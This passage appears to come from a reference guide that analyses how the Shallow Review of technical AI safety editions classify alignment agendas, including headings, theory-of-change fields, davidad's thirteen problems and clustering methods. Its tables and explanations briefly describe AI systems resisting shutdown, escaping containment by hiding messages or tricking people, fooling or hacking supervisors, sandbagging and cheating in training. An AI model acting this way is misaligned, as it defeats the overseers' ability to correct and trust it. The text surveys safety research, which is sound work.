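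In 2023 the lead author already preferred "blind output alignment" to "prosaic", but kept "prosaic" because it was well established. The alternative would have failed the new rule, since few engineers would like a name that implies they work blind. "Iterative" is neutral and accurate, because these teams train a model, look at what it does and train it again.

Even with the new name, those engineers would not endorse the rest of the entry. The team still described the work as a "non-agenda" and attributed to it a long chain of assumptions, for example that alignment is a superficial feature of a model and that models cannot easily deceive people without practice. The team did now label the theory of change "imputed", which at least told readers that the reviewers had reconstructed it. The rule about names is also hard to apply to this kind of agenda, because a thousand engineers in competing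 companies have nobody to speak for them, whereas Dovetail had a founder who could say what he wanted it to be called.

### The headings of 2024

In 2024 the team kept its four headings, added one and turned the section for large laboratories into a general heading for miscellaneous work.

| 2023 heading | 2024 heading | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Understand existing models | Understand existing models | Activation engineering left; research on interactions between language models went to the Graveyard |
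| Control the thing | Control the thing | Guaranteed safe AI arrived from theory |
| (none) | Safety by design | New, with one entry that had been under theory |
| Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Weak-to-strong generalization gained its own entry; Elicit left |
| Theory | Theory | Lost three of its five proposals for a complete solution |
| Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Miscellaneous | Grew from 6 entries to 18 |

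Guaranteed safe AI is the plan to have AI systems supply proofs that their recommended actions are safe, which a separate program can check. The 2023 review listed it as two entries, which the lead author hoped would merge. Those entries had an estimated six people in total, compared with 10 to 50 for the merged entry in 2024. Part of the increase comes from the 2024 entry's wider scope, since it also names prominent researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio, who were in neither 2023 entry.

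"Safety by design" here had the narrow meaning of finding ways to avoid deep learning, the method behind all the leading models. Its only entry was work by the company Conjecture on software that imitates human reasoning in steps people can follow. The project did not fit well under the other headings because it is a plan for building a different kind of AI system, whereas most of the other agendas try to make the existing kind safer.

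Some of these moves reflect a reviewer's change of mind more than a change in the research. The 2023 team filed Elicit, Ought's research assistant, under scalable oversight. The 2024 team moved it to "Miscellaneous" but kept the summary and theory of change word for word. Larks's readers had argued three years earlier over whether Elicit was alignment research.

### The trouble with "Miscellaneous"

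The 2024 team remarked that a lot of the "juiciest" work was under "Miscellaneous", "suggesting that our taxonomy isn't right, or that tree data structures aren't". Better headings can fix a flawed taxonomy, but if the tree structure is at fault, the problem will recur under any headings.

Almost all of the eighteen entries under "Miscellaneous" are organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind's alignment team, the UK and US AI safety institutes and the non-profit Apollo Research. The team described the heading as a place for work that was hard to classify and for groups "making lots of bets rather than following one agenda". A company that does interpretability, evaluations and training research doesn't fit under any single agenda. The section is in effect a short Larks-style review, sorted by organization, at the end of a review sorted by agenda.

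Much of the work under this heading also appears elsewhere in the tree. The entry for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, lists five outputs for 2024. Three of them also appear under evaluations and a fourth under activation engineering. The fifth, a method for making safeguards harder to remove from freely downloadable models, appears only here.

Other entries support one or the other of the team's explanations. Palisade Research demonstrates how well AI systems can hack computers, to alert people who work in security. The tree had no heading for security, a gap that a new heading would fill. Max Tegmark's group at MIT extracts the procedures a model has learned and tries to rebuild them in a form that a program can verify. The first half of that work belongs with interpretability and the second with guaranteed safe AI, and no choice of headings would give it one obvious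 place. Of the three cases, only this one really counts against trees. Mixing two units in one list seems to have caused more of the trouble than the tree structure did, though the team's suspicion about trees was reasonable.

The team also called the agenda "an odd unit" in 2024, partly because it leaves out exploratory research, "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". This is a more serious problem than the untidy "Miscellaneous" heading at the end, because such work does not appear there either.

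### Agendas that went missing

The team built the 2024 edition from the 2023 list. It searched conferences, preprints and the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and added any agendas that seemed relevant. It moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate list, and agendas it knew to be inactive to the Graveyard.

Neither list is a reliable sign that work has stopped. The Graveyard includes David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, but the same edition lists his laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active. Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight", the checking of a model's written reasoning, was one person's summer project in Larsen and Lifland's table and later appeared on the list of agendas without public output. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has an entry for a very similar idea, "Chain of thought monitoring", with seventeen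 outputs.

The 2024 edition initially left out Steven Byrnes's agenda. Byrnes studies the brain circuits that he thinks produce human social and moral instincts, in the hope of building something comparable into AI. The 2023 edition had listed this as "Social-instinct AGI", under "Control the thing", with a staff of one. When the 2024 edition came out, Byrnes noted in the comments that he was no longer listed and linked to a summary of his research that year. The team replied that it had added the entry back under the same heading.

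Nobody in the exchange explained the omission. The restored entry lists three works from 2024, including the summary Byrnes had linked to, so a lack of output was not the reason. The team spent about an hour on each entry, and one researcher's project is easy to miss in a list of that length. If Byrnes had not happened to read the review and comment on it, someone comparing the two editions would probably have concluded that he had stopped the work. The 2024 list now includes his entry, so only the comments show that it was ever missing.

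The 2025 edition renames Byrnes's agenda "Brainlike-AGI Safety" and puts it under a new heading, "Safety by construction". Part of the summary is unchanged from 2023, so searching for "hardwired brain circuitry" still finds the agenda in all three editions.

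## By theory of change: the fields attached to each agenda

The Shallow Review team fills in a set of fields beneath each agenda's title. All three editions have a field for the theory of change, which for Byrnes's agenda explains why studying human brain circuits might make AI safer, something a reader couldn't learn from a keyword search. Since 2024 the team has also recorded which problem an agenda addresses, what kind of research it is, and how hard a version of alignment its researchers have in mind. These fields let a reader see when two agendas under the same heading rest on opposite expectations about AI.

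### The questions in each edition

The theories of change vary in detail. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives four steps for behaviour alignment theory, which uses formal models to predict how powerful AI systems would act. Researchers form hypotheses about such systems, prove when the hypotheses hold, test them where they can, and use the results to design better training. The theory of change for tests that track progress towards human-level AI is a single line, which states only that the tests help people predict timelines and become aware of the risk. One 2024 entry has question marks for both its summary and its theory of change.

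The field for Yudkowsky's operational criteria, which the team left unscored in 2023, covered five qualities. Trustworthy command means having leaders whom others could trust with a dangerous technology. Closure is the ability to keep discoveries from spreading. Operational security (opsec) is protection against spies and thieves. The other two are commitment to the common good and "alignment mindset", roughly the habit of looking hard for ways one's own safety plan could fail.

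These criteria suit an organization building powerful AI better than they suit an agenda. Engineers in competing companies carry out prosaic alignment, for example, so it has no single command to trust. A group could also meet all five criteria while working on a wrong idea. The team did try to fill in the three fields it added in 2024, and it borrowed their possible values from other people.

### Thirteen problems from one research programme

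David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published the list of problems in 2023 as *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. He wrote it to explain how his plan, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each problem if the plan proved feasible. Under Safeguarded AI, people would keep a very capable AI in a sealed computing environment and accept only plans that a separate program can check against a written safety specification.

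The post proposes an answer to each problem. A system with a goal has reason to stop people from pressing its off switch, so davidad would build in a timer that shuts it down anyway. A system in a sealed environment might hide messages in the plans it hands over, so he would limit the plans' complexity to leave too little room for a hidden message.

The table shows how many agendas the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists for each problem, using the review's labels. A pivotal process is a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

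| Problem | Meaning | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Value is fragile and hard to specify | People cannot fully write down what they want, and small errors could be catastrophic | 24 |
| 2. Corrigibility is anti-natural | A system with a goal has reasons to resist correction and shutdown | 6 |
| 3. Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | Preventing a catastrophe may itself take dangerous AI | 1 |
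| 4. Goals misgeneralize out of distribution | Goals learned in training may lead to unintended behaviour in new situations | 29 |
| 5. Instrumental convergence | Systems with different final goals will all tend to seek survival and resources | 8 |
| 6. Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans | People may be unable to check the plan that would save them | 0 |
| 7. Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | People may approve harmful actions that look good | 26 |
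| 8. Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | Automatic monitors have flaws that a capable system could exploit | 13 |
| 9. Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake | The gap in intelligence may rule out real negotiation over values | 3 |
| 10. Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe | Humans do great harm too | 3 |
| 11. Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | Competition may reward those who skip safety work | 3 |
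| 12. A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself | A contained system could escape, for example by hiding messages or tricking people by email | 8 |
| 13. Fair, sane pivotal processes | Any such process should benefit all citizens as fairly as possible | 4 |

The team shortened several of davidad's labels and changed the meaning of at least one. His twelfth problem concerns an unsafe superintelligence, but the team's label refers to AGI, which usually means AI at about the human level. The team's label for the eleventh problem omits his warning that a rival might get its superintelligence by stealing yours. The posts call the list "orthodox", but the website describes the problems as noncanonical and as the core of one particular view of the field.

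### What the counts measure

The counts add up to 128, more than the review's roughly 70 agendas, because the team can list several problems for one agenda. Guaranteed safe AI, for example, has five. Each count is the team's best guess at how many agendas would make an impact on the problem if they succeeded. It doesn't measure how likely they are to succeed or how much work is going on.

There are 24 agendas for fragile values and six for corrigibility, but the ratio of people working on them is probably much larger than four to one. Five of the six corrigibility agendas have staff estimates, which total 13 to 45 full-time equivalents. Just one of the 24 agendas for fragile values, the use of AI-generated data for alignment training, has an estimated 50 to 150.

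Iterative alignment, the largest body of work, adds nothing to any of the counts because it has no listed problem in 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had explained why in the problem field, saying that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing". Many engineers in the companies do not think about their work in davidad's terms, so a list of his problems leaves them out.

Other gaps look more like oversights. The team listed fragile values as a problem for Byrnes's agenda in 2024 but listed no problem in 2025, although the theory of change was nearly the same. Control likewise lost its one listed problem, the escape of a boxed system. The team gave no reason for either change. If it had kept both tags, the website would show 25 agendas for fragile values and nine for the escape of a boxed system.

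The sixth problem has a zero because the 2024 team declared it largely outside its review, along with three others that it used only rarely and with "large error bars". But davidad does have an answer to the sixth problem, which is for people to check only the safety specification, since it is much simpler than the plan. He hoped his version of guaranteed safe AI would deal with all thirteen problems, while the 2025 entry for that agenda, which names him among its researchers, lists five.

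The Shallow Review's scope also affects its coverage of the eleventh problem, that someone else will deploy a dangerous system first. The three agendas under this problem are defending training data against sabotage, making safeguards harder to strip from open models, and searching for neglected methods that improve safety and capability together. None of them would stop a determined competitor. For that, davidad proposes a worldwide limit on computing power, enforced by monitoring, but the Shallow Review excludes policy work of that sort. A reader who judged by these three agendas would badly underestimate how many people are working on the race between developers.

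### Ngo's grid

The other two fields come from *Defining alignment research*, a post by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Ngo used two scales to distinguish alignment research from work that mainly makes AI more capable. One runs from studying what a model does to studying how it works inside. The other runs from studying a model's average performance to studying its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mainly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. He thought research that reduces risk tends to focus on internal workings and worst behaviour.

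The Shallow Review team used three values from each scale, which makes a grid of nine cells, and then added a row of its own. The row a piece of work goes in depends on its general approach:

- Engineering means adjusting a model's outputs by trial and error.
- Behavioural work tries to understand how a model's outputs depend on its inputs.
- Cognitive work tries to understand the algorithms inside the model.
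- Maths and philosophy, the team's addition, supplies concepts for the other three.

The columns are the target cases. The 2024 edition defined the optimistic case by conditions such as these: a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, models cannot deceive people convincingly at the first attempt, training does not produce internal processes with lasting goals of their own, and dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive successfully without practice, pass hidden messages in ordinary text and interfere with their own training. The pessimistic case covers the very wide range of situations in between.

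Ngo called the first column "average-case". The team changed it to "optimistic-case" in 2024 and went back to "average" in 2025. The scale's meaning also changed. Ngo's scale is about which of a model's actions a researcher studies, while the team's is about how difficult alignment turns out to be, so the same work can fall in different places on the two. Red-teamers attack a model to find its rare failures, which seems to be worst-case work in Ngo's sense. The team put red-teaming under the pessimistic case in 2024 and the average case in 2025.

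### Twelve agendas in the grid

Five of the agendas in the next table appear here for the first time. Sparse coding separates a model's internal activity into components that match recognisable concepts. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge or habits from a trained model. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general. Sandbagging evals test whether a model hides its abilities. Extracting latent knowledge means trying to read information from a model's internals that is missing from its answers.

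The table arranges twelve agendas from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* by the values the review team gave them. An asterisk marks an agenda that appears in two rows because it has two approaches.

| Approach | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Sparse coding* | Unlearning* | Control*, Guaranteed safe AI*, Debate* |
| Behavioural | Capability evals | Emergent misalignment, Sandbagging evals | Control* |
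| Cognitive | Sparse coding* | Unlearning*, Lie detectors | Reverse engineering, Extracting latent knowledge, Guaranteed safe AI*, Debate* |
| Maths and philosophy | | | Behaviour alignment theory |

Cognitive work for the worst case is the most crowded cell, with four of the twelve. Researchers who expect a model to deceive them have a reason to look inside it, since they cannot rely on its behavior. Control is an exception because its procedures are meant to contain a deceptive model without anyone having to understand it.

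Two cells in the bottom row are empty, which could be an accident of selection. In a larger sample of thirty-three 2025 entries, classified the same way, four have a target case of "mixed" or "varies" and fit no column. Among the rest, the cognitive worst-case cell grows to nine agendas, and the pessimistic cell of the bottom row gains one. The average-case cell for maths and philosophy stays empty, which makes sense because anyone who expects today's methods to work has little reason to look for new foundations. The larger sample still has nothing from the review's section on training data, so its engineering row probably has too few agendas.

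As with headings, the number of entries in a cell does not show how many people work on them. In 2024 the team put iterative alignment under engineering for the optimistic case and estimated that more than 1,000 people worked on it, more than on all the entries in the cognitive worst-case cell combined.

Comparisons between years are even less reliable. Activation engineering moved from the pessimistic case in 2024 to the average case in 2025, while the study of how structure forms during training moved from the pessimistic case to the worst case. The theories of change for both agendas hardly changed. Comparing the grids for the two years would make interpretability researchers appear to be splitting into optimists and pessimists, but the only clear change is in the reviewers' judgement.

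Sorting by approach also requires some manual cleanup. The 2025 labels include "cognitivist science", "cognitive / engineering" and "engineering / cognitive", and a spreadsheet will treat the last two as different values unless a reader merges them first.

### Guessing other people's reasons

When researchers have not published a theory of change, the team writes one for them, and its treatment of prosaic alignment shows how such a guess can stop being marked as a guess. The 2023 entry listed "imputed assumptions", which the team had not seen any of the companies state, and separately gave the best argument the team could make for the work. That argument was that developers can notice and correct some of the ways training goes too far, which might reduce the risk a lot.

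In 2024 the team moved the assumptions into the theory-of-change field, still marked as imputed, and left out the better argument. In 2025 it put a longer version in quotation marks without naming a speaker and dropped the word "imputed", so a newcomer could easily take the passage for a company's own statement.

That passage is the general theory of change for a group of six entries, and it fits some of them badly. It assumes that training a model towards what people want will also keep it away from what they don't want. Inoculation prompting, one of the six, addresses a case where this fails. A model that learns a mild form of cheating during training may also start to misbehave in other ways. Researchers therefore tell the model during training to cheat in that mild way, so that it does not learn misbehaviour as a general habit.

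Steering, another of the six, overlaps heavily with activation engineering. The team lists activation engineering under interpretability and gives it a much more modest theory of change, which is to test ideas about how models work and add one more layer of defence. The assumptions a reader associates with steering will therefore depend on which of the two headings they look under.

The conflict is sharpest for a paper on a form of debate by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, which the team lists in two places with incompatible assumptions. One is the iterative alignment group, whose general theory assumes, among other things, that models can't deceive people without practice. The other is debate, which targets the worst case, defined as including successful deception.

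Researchers have corrected some of the guesses. Alex Altair told the team in 2024 that his work was "definitely not worst-case" and that the team should not list the ninth problem for him. He said he hoped to clarify the problems so that others could solve or avoid them. The team changed the target case to pessimistic and replaced the list of problems with his explanation. A researcher in collective intelligence, the use of AI to help people coordinate, objected that the work was for every level of difficulty, not only the optimistic one, but the entry still lists "optimistic". When another reader asked whether two of davidad's problems covered the whole agenda, the researcher answered that this "cuts off some nuance".

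According to *Methodology*, the team asked ten friends in the field to read the draft of the 2025 edition, and then asked fifty researchers to look at the parts they knew best. This probably removed some errors, but the team does not report how many of the fifty replied, or whether they checked the fields as well as the lists of papers. Readers can rely on a theory of change when the entry quotes or links to the researchers' own version, and can otherwise treat it as an outsider's reading.

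### Assumptions that a heading leaves out

Even an outsider's reading of an agenda's theory of change can be useful, because it gives people something definite to dispute. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning staying accurate and on training not teaching the model to disguise it. The theory of change includes this condition, while the heading only names the technique. Extracting latent knowledge is also meant to catch a deceptive model, but it is supposed to work when the model's words are false. A funder who doubts that models will keep reasoning honestly in writing can find a reason to prefer the second agenda in the theories of change, but not in the names of the techniques.

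The field also shows where a plan depends on people outside the research. Capability evals don't make models safer by themselves, and in 2024 the team called evals "arguably not itself safety work". The theory is that companies and regulators will learn in time which precautions they need, so it fails if they ignore the results. The non-profit Transluce builds open tools that use AI to explain other AI systems. Part of its theory is that companies will invite it to improve their procedures, which they may not do even if its published work is sound.

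Larks's readers had to argue over Ought's Elicit in the comments, but the 2024 Shallow Review has room for that argument in its theory-of-change field. The field gives both of the co-founder's reasons, so a sceptic can reject the one about better reasoning and still take seriously the one about supervising the steps of an AI's work.

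## By technique: the 2025 Shallow Review

The Shallow Review team rebuilt the review's headings in 2025. The headings in the two earlier editions began with "Understand existing models" and "Control the thing". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* mainly divides the field into black-box and white-box work, a change the team called major. The team also grouped agendas more by type of solution and less by the people behind them.

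Under the old headings, much interpretability research could have gone in two places. The new headings depend on what researchers use, which a reader can usually tell from the paper. The distinction also matters in practice because a university group can send questions to a company's model but usually can't inspect its internals, so it needs a model that anyone can download for much white-box work.

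### The headings

The 2025 tree has eight main headings, followed by short lists of groups without public output and of inactive agendas. The table shows the number of entries under each heading and the sum of the output counts the team gives for them. The outputs are mostly papers and posts.

| Heading | Entries | Outputs | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 5 companies | 54 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, with notes on others |
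| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | Iterative alignment, control, monitoring, model psychology, better data, goal robustness |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | Interpretability |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | Guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI, brainlike AGI |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | Weak-to-strong generalization, debate and other uses of AI to supervise AI |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | Agent foundations, corrigibility and other mathematical or philosophical work |
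| Multi-agent first | 6 | 62 | Alignment with groups and institutions, and among several AI systems |
| Evals | 12 | 183 | Tests of what models can do or tend to do |

The team lists six new sections. "Labs" and "Multi-agent first" are main headings, and "Better data" is a group of five agendas on the data that models learn from. The other three are single entries. Model specs are written descriptions of how a model should behave, which developers use in training. Character training shapes a model's personality, for example to make it honest and less likely to flatter. Representation geometry is the search for simple structure in how a model encodes information internally.

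Only two of the seven research headings depend on whether researchers use a model's internals, and those two contain 39 of the 74 agendas and about 55% of the outputs. The other five are based on other criteria, such as who does the supervising ("Make AI solve it") or the style of the work ("Theory"). Evals mostly use a model's inputs and outputs, so they could have gone under black-box safety, but the team thought there were too many to include there.

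### The Labs section

The "Labs" heading brings back sorting by organization, but only for large companies. It replaces part of the old "Miscellaneous" heading. Two non-profits listed there, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, no longer have entries, so donors can't look them up, though their papers can still appear under an agenda. The team also stopped collecting public funding figures, although a few amounts remain in individual entries.

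The section opens by comparing the five companies. The team estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of employees at the company with the largest share and less than 1% at the one with the smallest. Across the companies, the leadership's stated probability of an AI catastrophe ranges from about zero to 25%, and each company's average across three outside safety ratings ranges from 17% to 51%.

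Each company's entry then lists its safety teams, critics, funders and any published plan for alignment. Google DeepMind has such a plan. For OpenAI, the reviewers wrote "None", adding that one of its researchers, Boaz Barak, has offered personal views. Anthropic's entry lists thirteen teams, including one for model welfare, with question marks where the reviewers were unsure who led a team. xAI's entry lists no outputs.

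The 2025 Shallow Review covers seven Chinese companies in one subsection, which mostly describes how capable their models are. It says that these companies often do not attempt to be safe and that academic safety research in China is growing, but it names no safety teams or papers there. The remarks about capability date from late 2025 and went out of date faster than the rest of the review.

### From 3,300 links to about 800

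The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. According to *Methodology*, the team built it in roughly these steps:

1. It collected links by hand during the year and drafted a tree from the 2024 list, its own knowledge and the first papers.
2. At about 300 links it began to write software for the rest. The software gathered every paper on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract.
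3. It added all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong posts about AI, other people's reading lists and conference pages.
4. A language model removed links that seemed irrelevant and gave the rest a provisional agenda.
5. The team found that this pass had systematic omissions, so people went through the filtered list in full and reclassified it.
6. Team members divided up the agendas, spent about two hours on each, and split or merged some of them as they worked.
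7. Outside researchers checked the draft.

A keyword search for "alignment" also returned papers on comparing genetic sequences, which the team filtered out. The team added "steerability" because some academics use that term instead. The review could easily miss work by someone who was not on the list of 120 researchers, used none of these words and did not post on the forums. The team warns that a paper's absence is not strong evidence that it is irrelevant.

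The team's figures appear inconsistent. The team puts the collection at more than 2,000 links in one place, more than 3,000 in another and 3,300 in a third. It also says that about 700 links from the raw scrape made it into the review, but that the review has about 800. The second discrepancy is easier to explain, because the many links the team added by hand after the scrape could account for the extra hundred.

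The outputs in the table above add up to 772 under the research headings and 826 with the companies, but these totals count a work again each time it is listed. The red-teaming entry, for example, lists both an Anthropic study of models acting as insider threats and an auditing tool called Petri twice. The number of separate works is therefore below 826, and the team does not say whether its own figure of 800 counts repeats. Both figures are good enough to show that the review grew a great deal in a year, but not to calculate what share of the field works on a given subject.

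Language models also introduced errors. A commenter who said the work was their own pointed out that the entry for the company AE Studio listed three papers under titles that did not exist, though the links led to real papers. A listed critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", did not exist either, and its link was a placeholder. The team has since corrected the titles and removed the critique.

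The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles, and the working links fit this explanation. The team had used language models to extract details such as titles, one simple task at a time, and said it watched the results closely. A similar error seems to remain. The entry for inoculation prompting credits one paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues, while the entry for synthetic data credits the same title to Said Boulite and colleagues. At least one credit must be wrong, so readers can trust the links more than the details printed beside them.

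### Where the black-box and white-box split strains

Unlearning is the clearest example of a topic that is hard to classify by technique. The team describes it as "a mixture of black-box and white-box approaches" but had to choose one main heading and put it under black-box. Within the entry, the team listed five papers as "mostly black-box" and eight as "mostly white-box", so the larger group is under the wrong main heading. One of the five "mostly black-box" papers also has "weight-space regularization" in its title, which refers to the numbers inside the model.

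The 2025 Shallow Review places all lie detectors under white-box safety, though it notes that researchers build both white-box and black-box ones. This grouping is reasonable, but a reader who wants every method that works without access to a model's internals has to search both the white-box and black-box sections.

The placement of steering is harder to defend. The team defines steering as changing a model's internal representations or the probabilities of its next words, but places it under black-box safety. Activation engineering, which is closely related, is under white-box safety. The 2024 review had brought such work together in one entry, and the 2025 review separates it again. The entry for in-context learning, also under black-box safety, includes a paper on which attention heads matter, even though attention heads are parts inside a model.

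Some agendas under the black-box heading don't fit either term. Data filtering happens before there is a trained model to examine, and assistance games are mathematical descriptions of how an AI could learn what a person wants. These agendas seem to be under "black-box" because they aren't interpretability, so the heading is partly a catch-all. The team itself calls "Model psychology", one of the black-box groups, a "bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing", and says that the white-box heading "isn't very conceptually clean" either.

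The review partly addresses this problem by listing some work in several places. For instance, a paper by Miles Wang and colleagues finds features inside a model that control emergent misalignment. The review lists it by company (OpenAI), by subject (character training and emergent misalignment) and by method (model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training).

Debate also appears twice, once as its own entry under "Make AI solve it" and once inside a black-box entry on using existing models to align new ones. The two entries share four papers, one of which, a sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, appears a third time under "Theory". This repetition is less helpful, because the two entries cover nearly the same subject and a newcomer can't tell why there are two.

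### How software can propose categories

The team drafted its tree before it had most of the papers. Software can instead group the papers first and then name the groups, usually in four steps. *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) used this procedure on 209 papers from an unrelated field. The researchers used a model to turn each abstract into a vector, a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers. They shortened the vectors, since grouping works poorly with so many numbers. A program then found groups of papers whose vectors were close together, and a language model read the abstracts in each group and wrote a title for the group.

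An example with invented numbers shows what "close" means. Suppose each vector counts how often three words appear in one paper's abstract, for three of the made-up papers from the first part of this reference.

| Paper | "weapons" | "training" | "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Exam | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Grader | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A common measure of similarity multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

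similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

For Filter and Exam this is 9 / (√13 × √13), or about 0.69. For Filter and Grader it is 6 / (√13 × √10), or about 0.53. The software would therefore put Filter with Exam because both abstracts mention weapons, which in this case has the effect of sorting by threat model, though the software wasn't instructed to do so. A reviewer sorting by technique would put Filter with Grader.

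Real vectors capture much more than word counts, but they still represent what a text is about and how its authors write. An agenda's aim or the people involved may hold it together, but an abstract may omit the aim and rarely includes who works with whom. Two papers can also share a method and most of their vocabulary even when their authors expect very different things from AI.

*Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on bias in AI, found a related effect. Software sorted the papers into four clusters. Papers on health mostly fell into one of them (87%), as did papers on recommender systems (85.5%). Papers on fairness in graphs, which are networks of connected items, were spread over all four, with no more than 47% in any one. The study concluded that graph-based fairness is a method applied to many subjects. Much of AI safety probably works the same way. Sparse coding, for instance,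 turns up in the 2025 review in papers on unlearning, steering and reasoning, so software that groups papers by subject could split that agenda across several groups.

People also have to make decisions when they use the software. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), researchers used an older method to sort 497 alignment papers into topics. They made a table X with a row for each abstract and a column for each word or two-word phrase, then searched for two smaller tables, W and H, whose product is close to X. W shows how strongly each paper belongs to each topic, and H shows which words make up each topic. The program then assigned each paper to the topic with the highest number in that paper's row of W.

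The researchers had to choose the number of topics in advance. The last step also assigns each paper to only one topic, even if it belongs almost equally to two. The same researchers had people label what each paper was trying to align AI with, and these labellers could give a paper several labels. They marked the target as unspecified 69 times.

### Attempts on the alignment literature

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at this for alignment in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They thought the field had become hard for newcomers to understand because researchers shared ideas quickly and in many different places. They collected articles from the Alignment Forum, arXiv and other sources, turned each title and abstract into a vector, and looked for clusters. In their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, they also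 reported that a program trained on the collection could find relevant articles they had missed.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports five clusters of research. Agent alignment covers systems trained to act in real or simulated environments, and tool alignment covers systems that classify, predict or generate without acting. The others include foundational theory and value alignment, which studies human preferences and how to stop AI from acting against them.

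These groups are sensible, but they are much broader than agendas. The tool cluster alone included interpretability, scalable oversight and language model alignment, which the 2025 Shallow Review puts under three main headings. The clusters are also dated. In 2022 language models counted as tools, but the 2025 review lists many papers on language models that act as agents, so one of the main boundaries between clusters would now split research on language models.

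The Shallow Review team tried automatic grouping in 2025 and reported only that it "wasn't very good". Asking a language model to revise the tree to fit the papers worked similarly poorly. The team gave no examples of what went wrong, so these results are weak evidence against automatic grouping in general. It published its code and the 3,300 candidate links, which would let someone else try, and said it was considering more specialised techniques.

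Other recent studies had mixed results with automatic maps. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which words occur together in peer-reviewed safety papers and found four clusters: trust and accountability, controlling agents safely under uncertainty, machine learning methods such as random forests, and cybersecurity. The map supports the paper's argument that AI safety continues older kinds of safety engineering, but it would be little help to someone choosing between debate and interpretability. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which covers both AI safety and AI ethics, used automatic maps to help design its categories but found the maps too coarse for detailed analysis unless someone also read the papers.

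The same researchers found that the wording of AI safety papers had moved closer to that of AI ethics papers over time. They warned that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, might have caused the recent part of this change. If so, a cluster could grow because more people wrote with the same software, even if their research had not changed.

Grouping papers by citation avoids some of these problems, since researchers tend to cite the people whose work they build on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched a citation map of science for clusters with many relevant papers. It chose the three areas (robustness, interpretability and reward learning) beforehand, so the search could not reveal an area nobody had thought of, and it noted that the three were not the whole field. The Emerging Technology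 Observatory, which clusters papers by both citations and wording, warns in its *Documentation* that some clusters have no single clear topic. It also warns that some cluster titles, which are written by language models, may be invented, even though it checks them with a second model and inspects a sample by hand.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 through 2026, based on its title and abstract. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers, and the yearly share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. It also gave each safety paper a subdomain and a reason, which readers can check on a website. This simpler method measures growth better than the clustering studies do, because it applies the same test to every year and readers can dispute particular decisions. However,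 someone has to define safety first, and the study covers only conference papers, while the Shallow Review includes many forum posts.

Counting by topic can also overstate the amount of safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* illustrates this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. By a rough count, papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because the safety technique had become standard practice, and most of those papers may now have little to do with safety. The 2025 Shallow Review lists 43 outputs under all of iterative alignment, so its reviewers clearly left out most of that literature. They had to decide which papers still belonged to the field, and could not have done so by comparing the papers' wording.

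### A taxonomy by research area

In 2025, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI published another scheme, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, which sorts 31 topics into eight categories by research area instead of by threat model or stage of development. The researcher warned that it was probably biased towards familiar areas. It gives short definitions and examples of the topics but does not list papers, staff estimates or research groups.

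Some agendas that the 2025 Shallow Review separates have an obvious place in this list. Debate and weak-to-strong generalization both belong to scalable oversight, which has no heading in the Shallow Review, although several entries refer to it. Unlearning is next to interpretability, and most papers in the Shallow Review's unlearning entry would fit there. The list also includes subjects that the Shallow Review omits or barely covers, such as privacy, model theft, and watermarks that show who made a model or a text. The last group contains work that the researcher considered less closely associated with safety, such as fairness and user interfaces.

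Sorting by research area still partly involves other properties. Runtime monitoring applies to systems in use, and another topic covers the evidence developers need before they release a model, so both depend on the stage of development. Monitoring could also overlap with interpretability, as the Lie Detector example did. The researcher's list is easier to learn than the Shallow Review's tree, but it describes what people could work on and includes no papers, so a reader can't tell a crowded topic from an untouched one.

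One commenter turned *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* into a spreadsheet and invited others to fill in columns for each topic's theory of change, its main papers, the academic labs working on it, and whether it helps to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Most of these columns resemble the Shallow Review's entry fields. The commenter also asked what skills each topic builds, which is useful for students to know, but the Shallow Review has no field for it.

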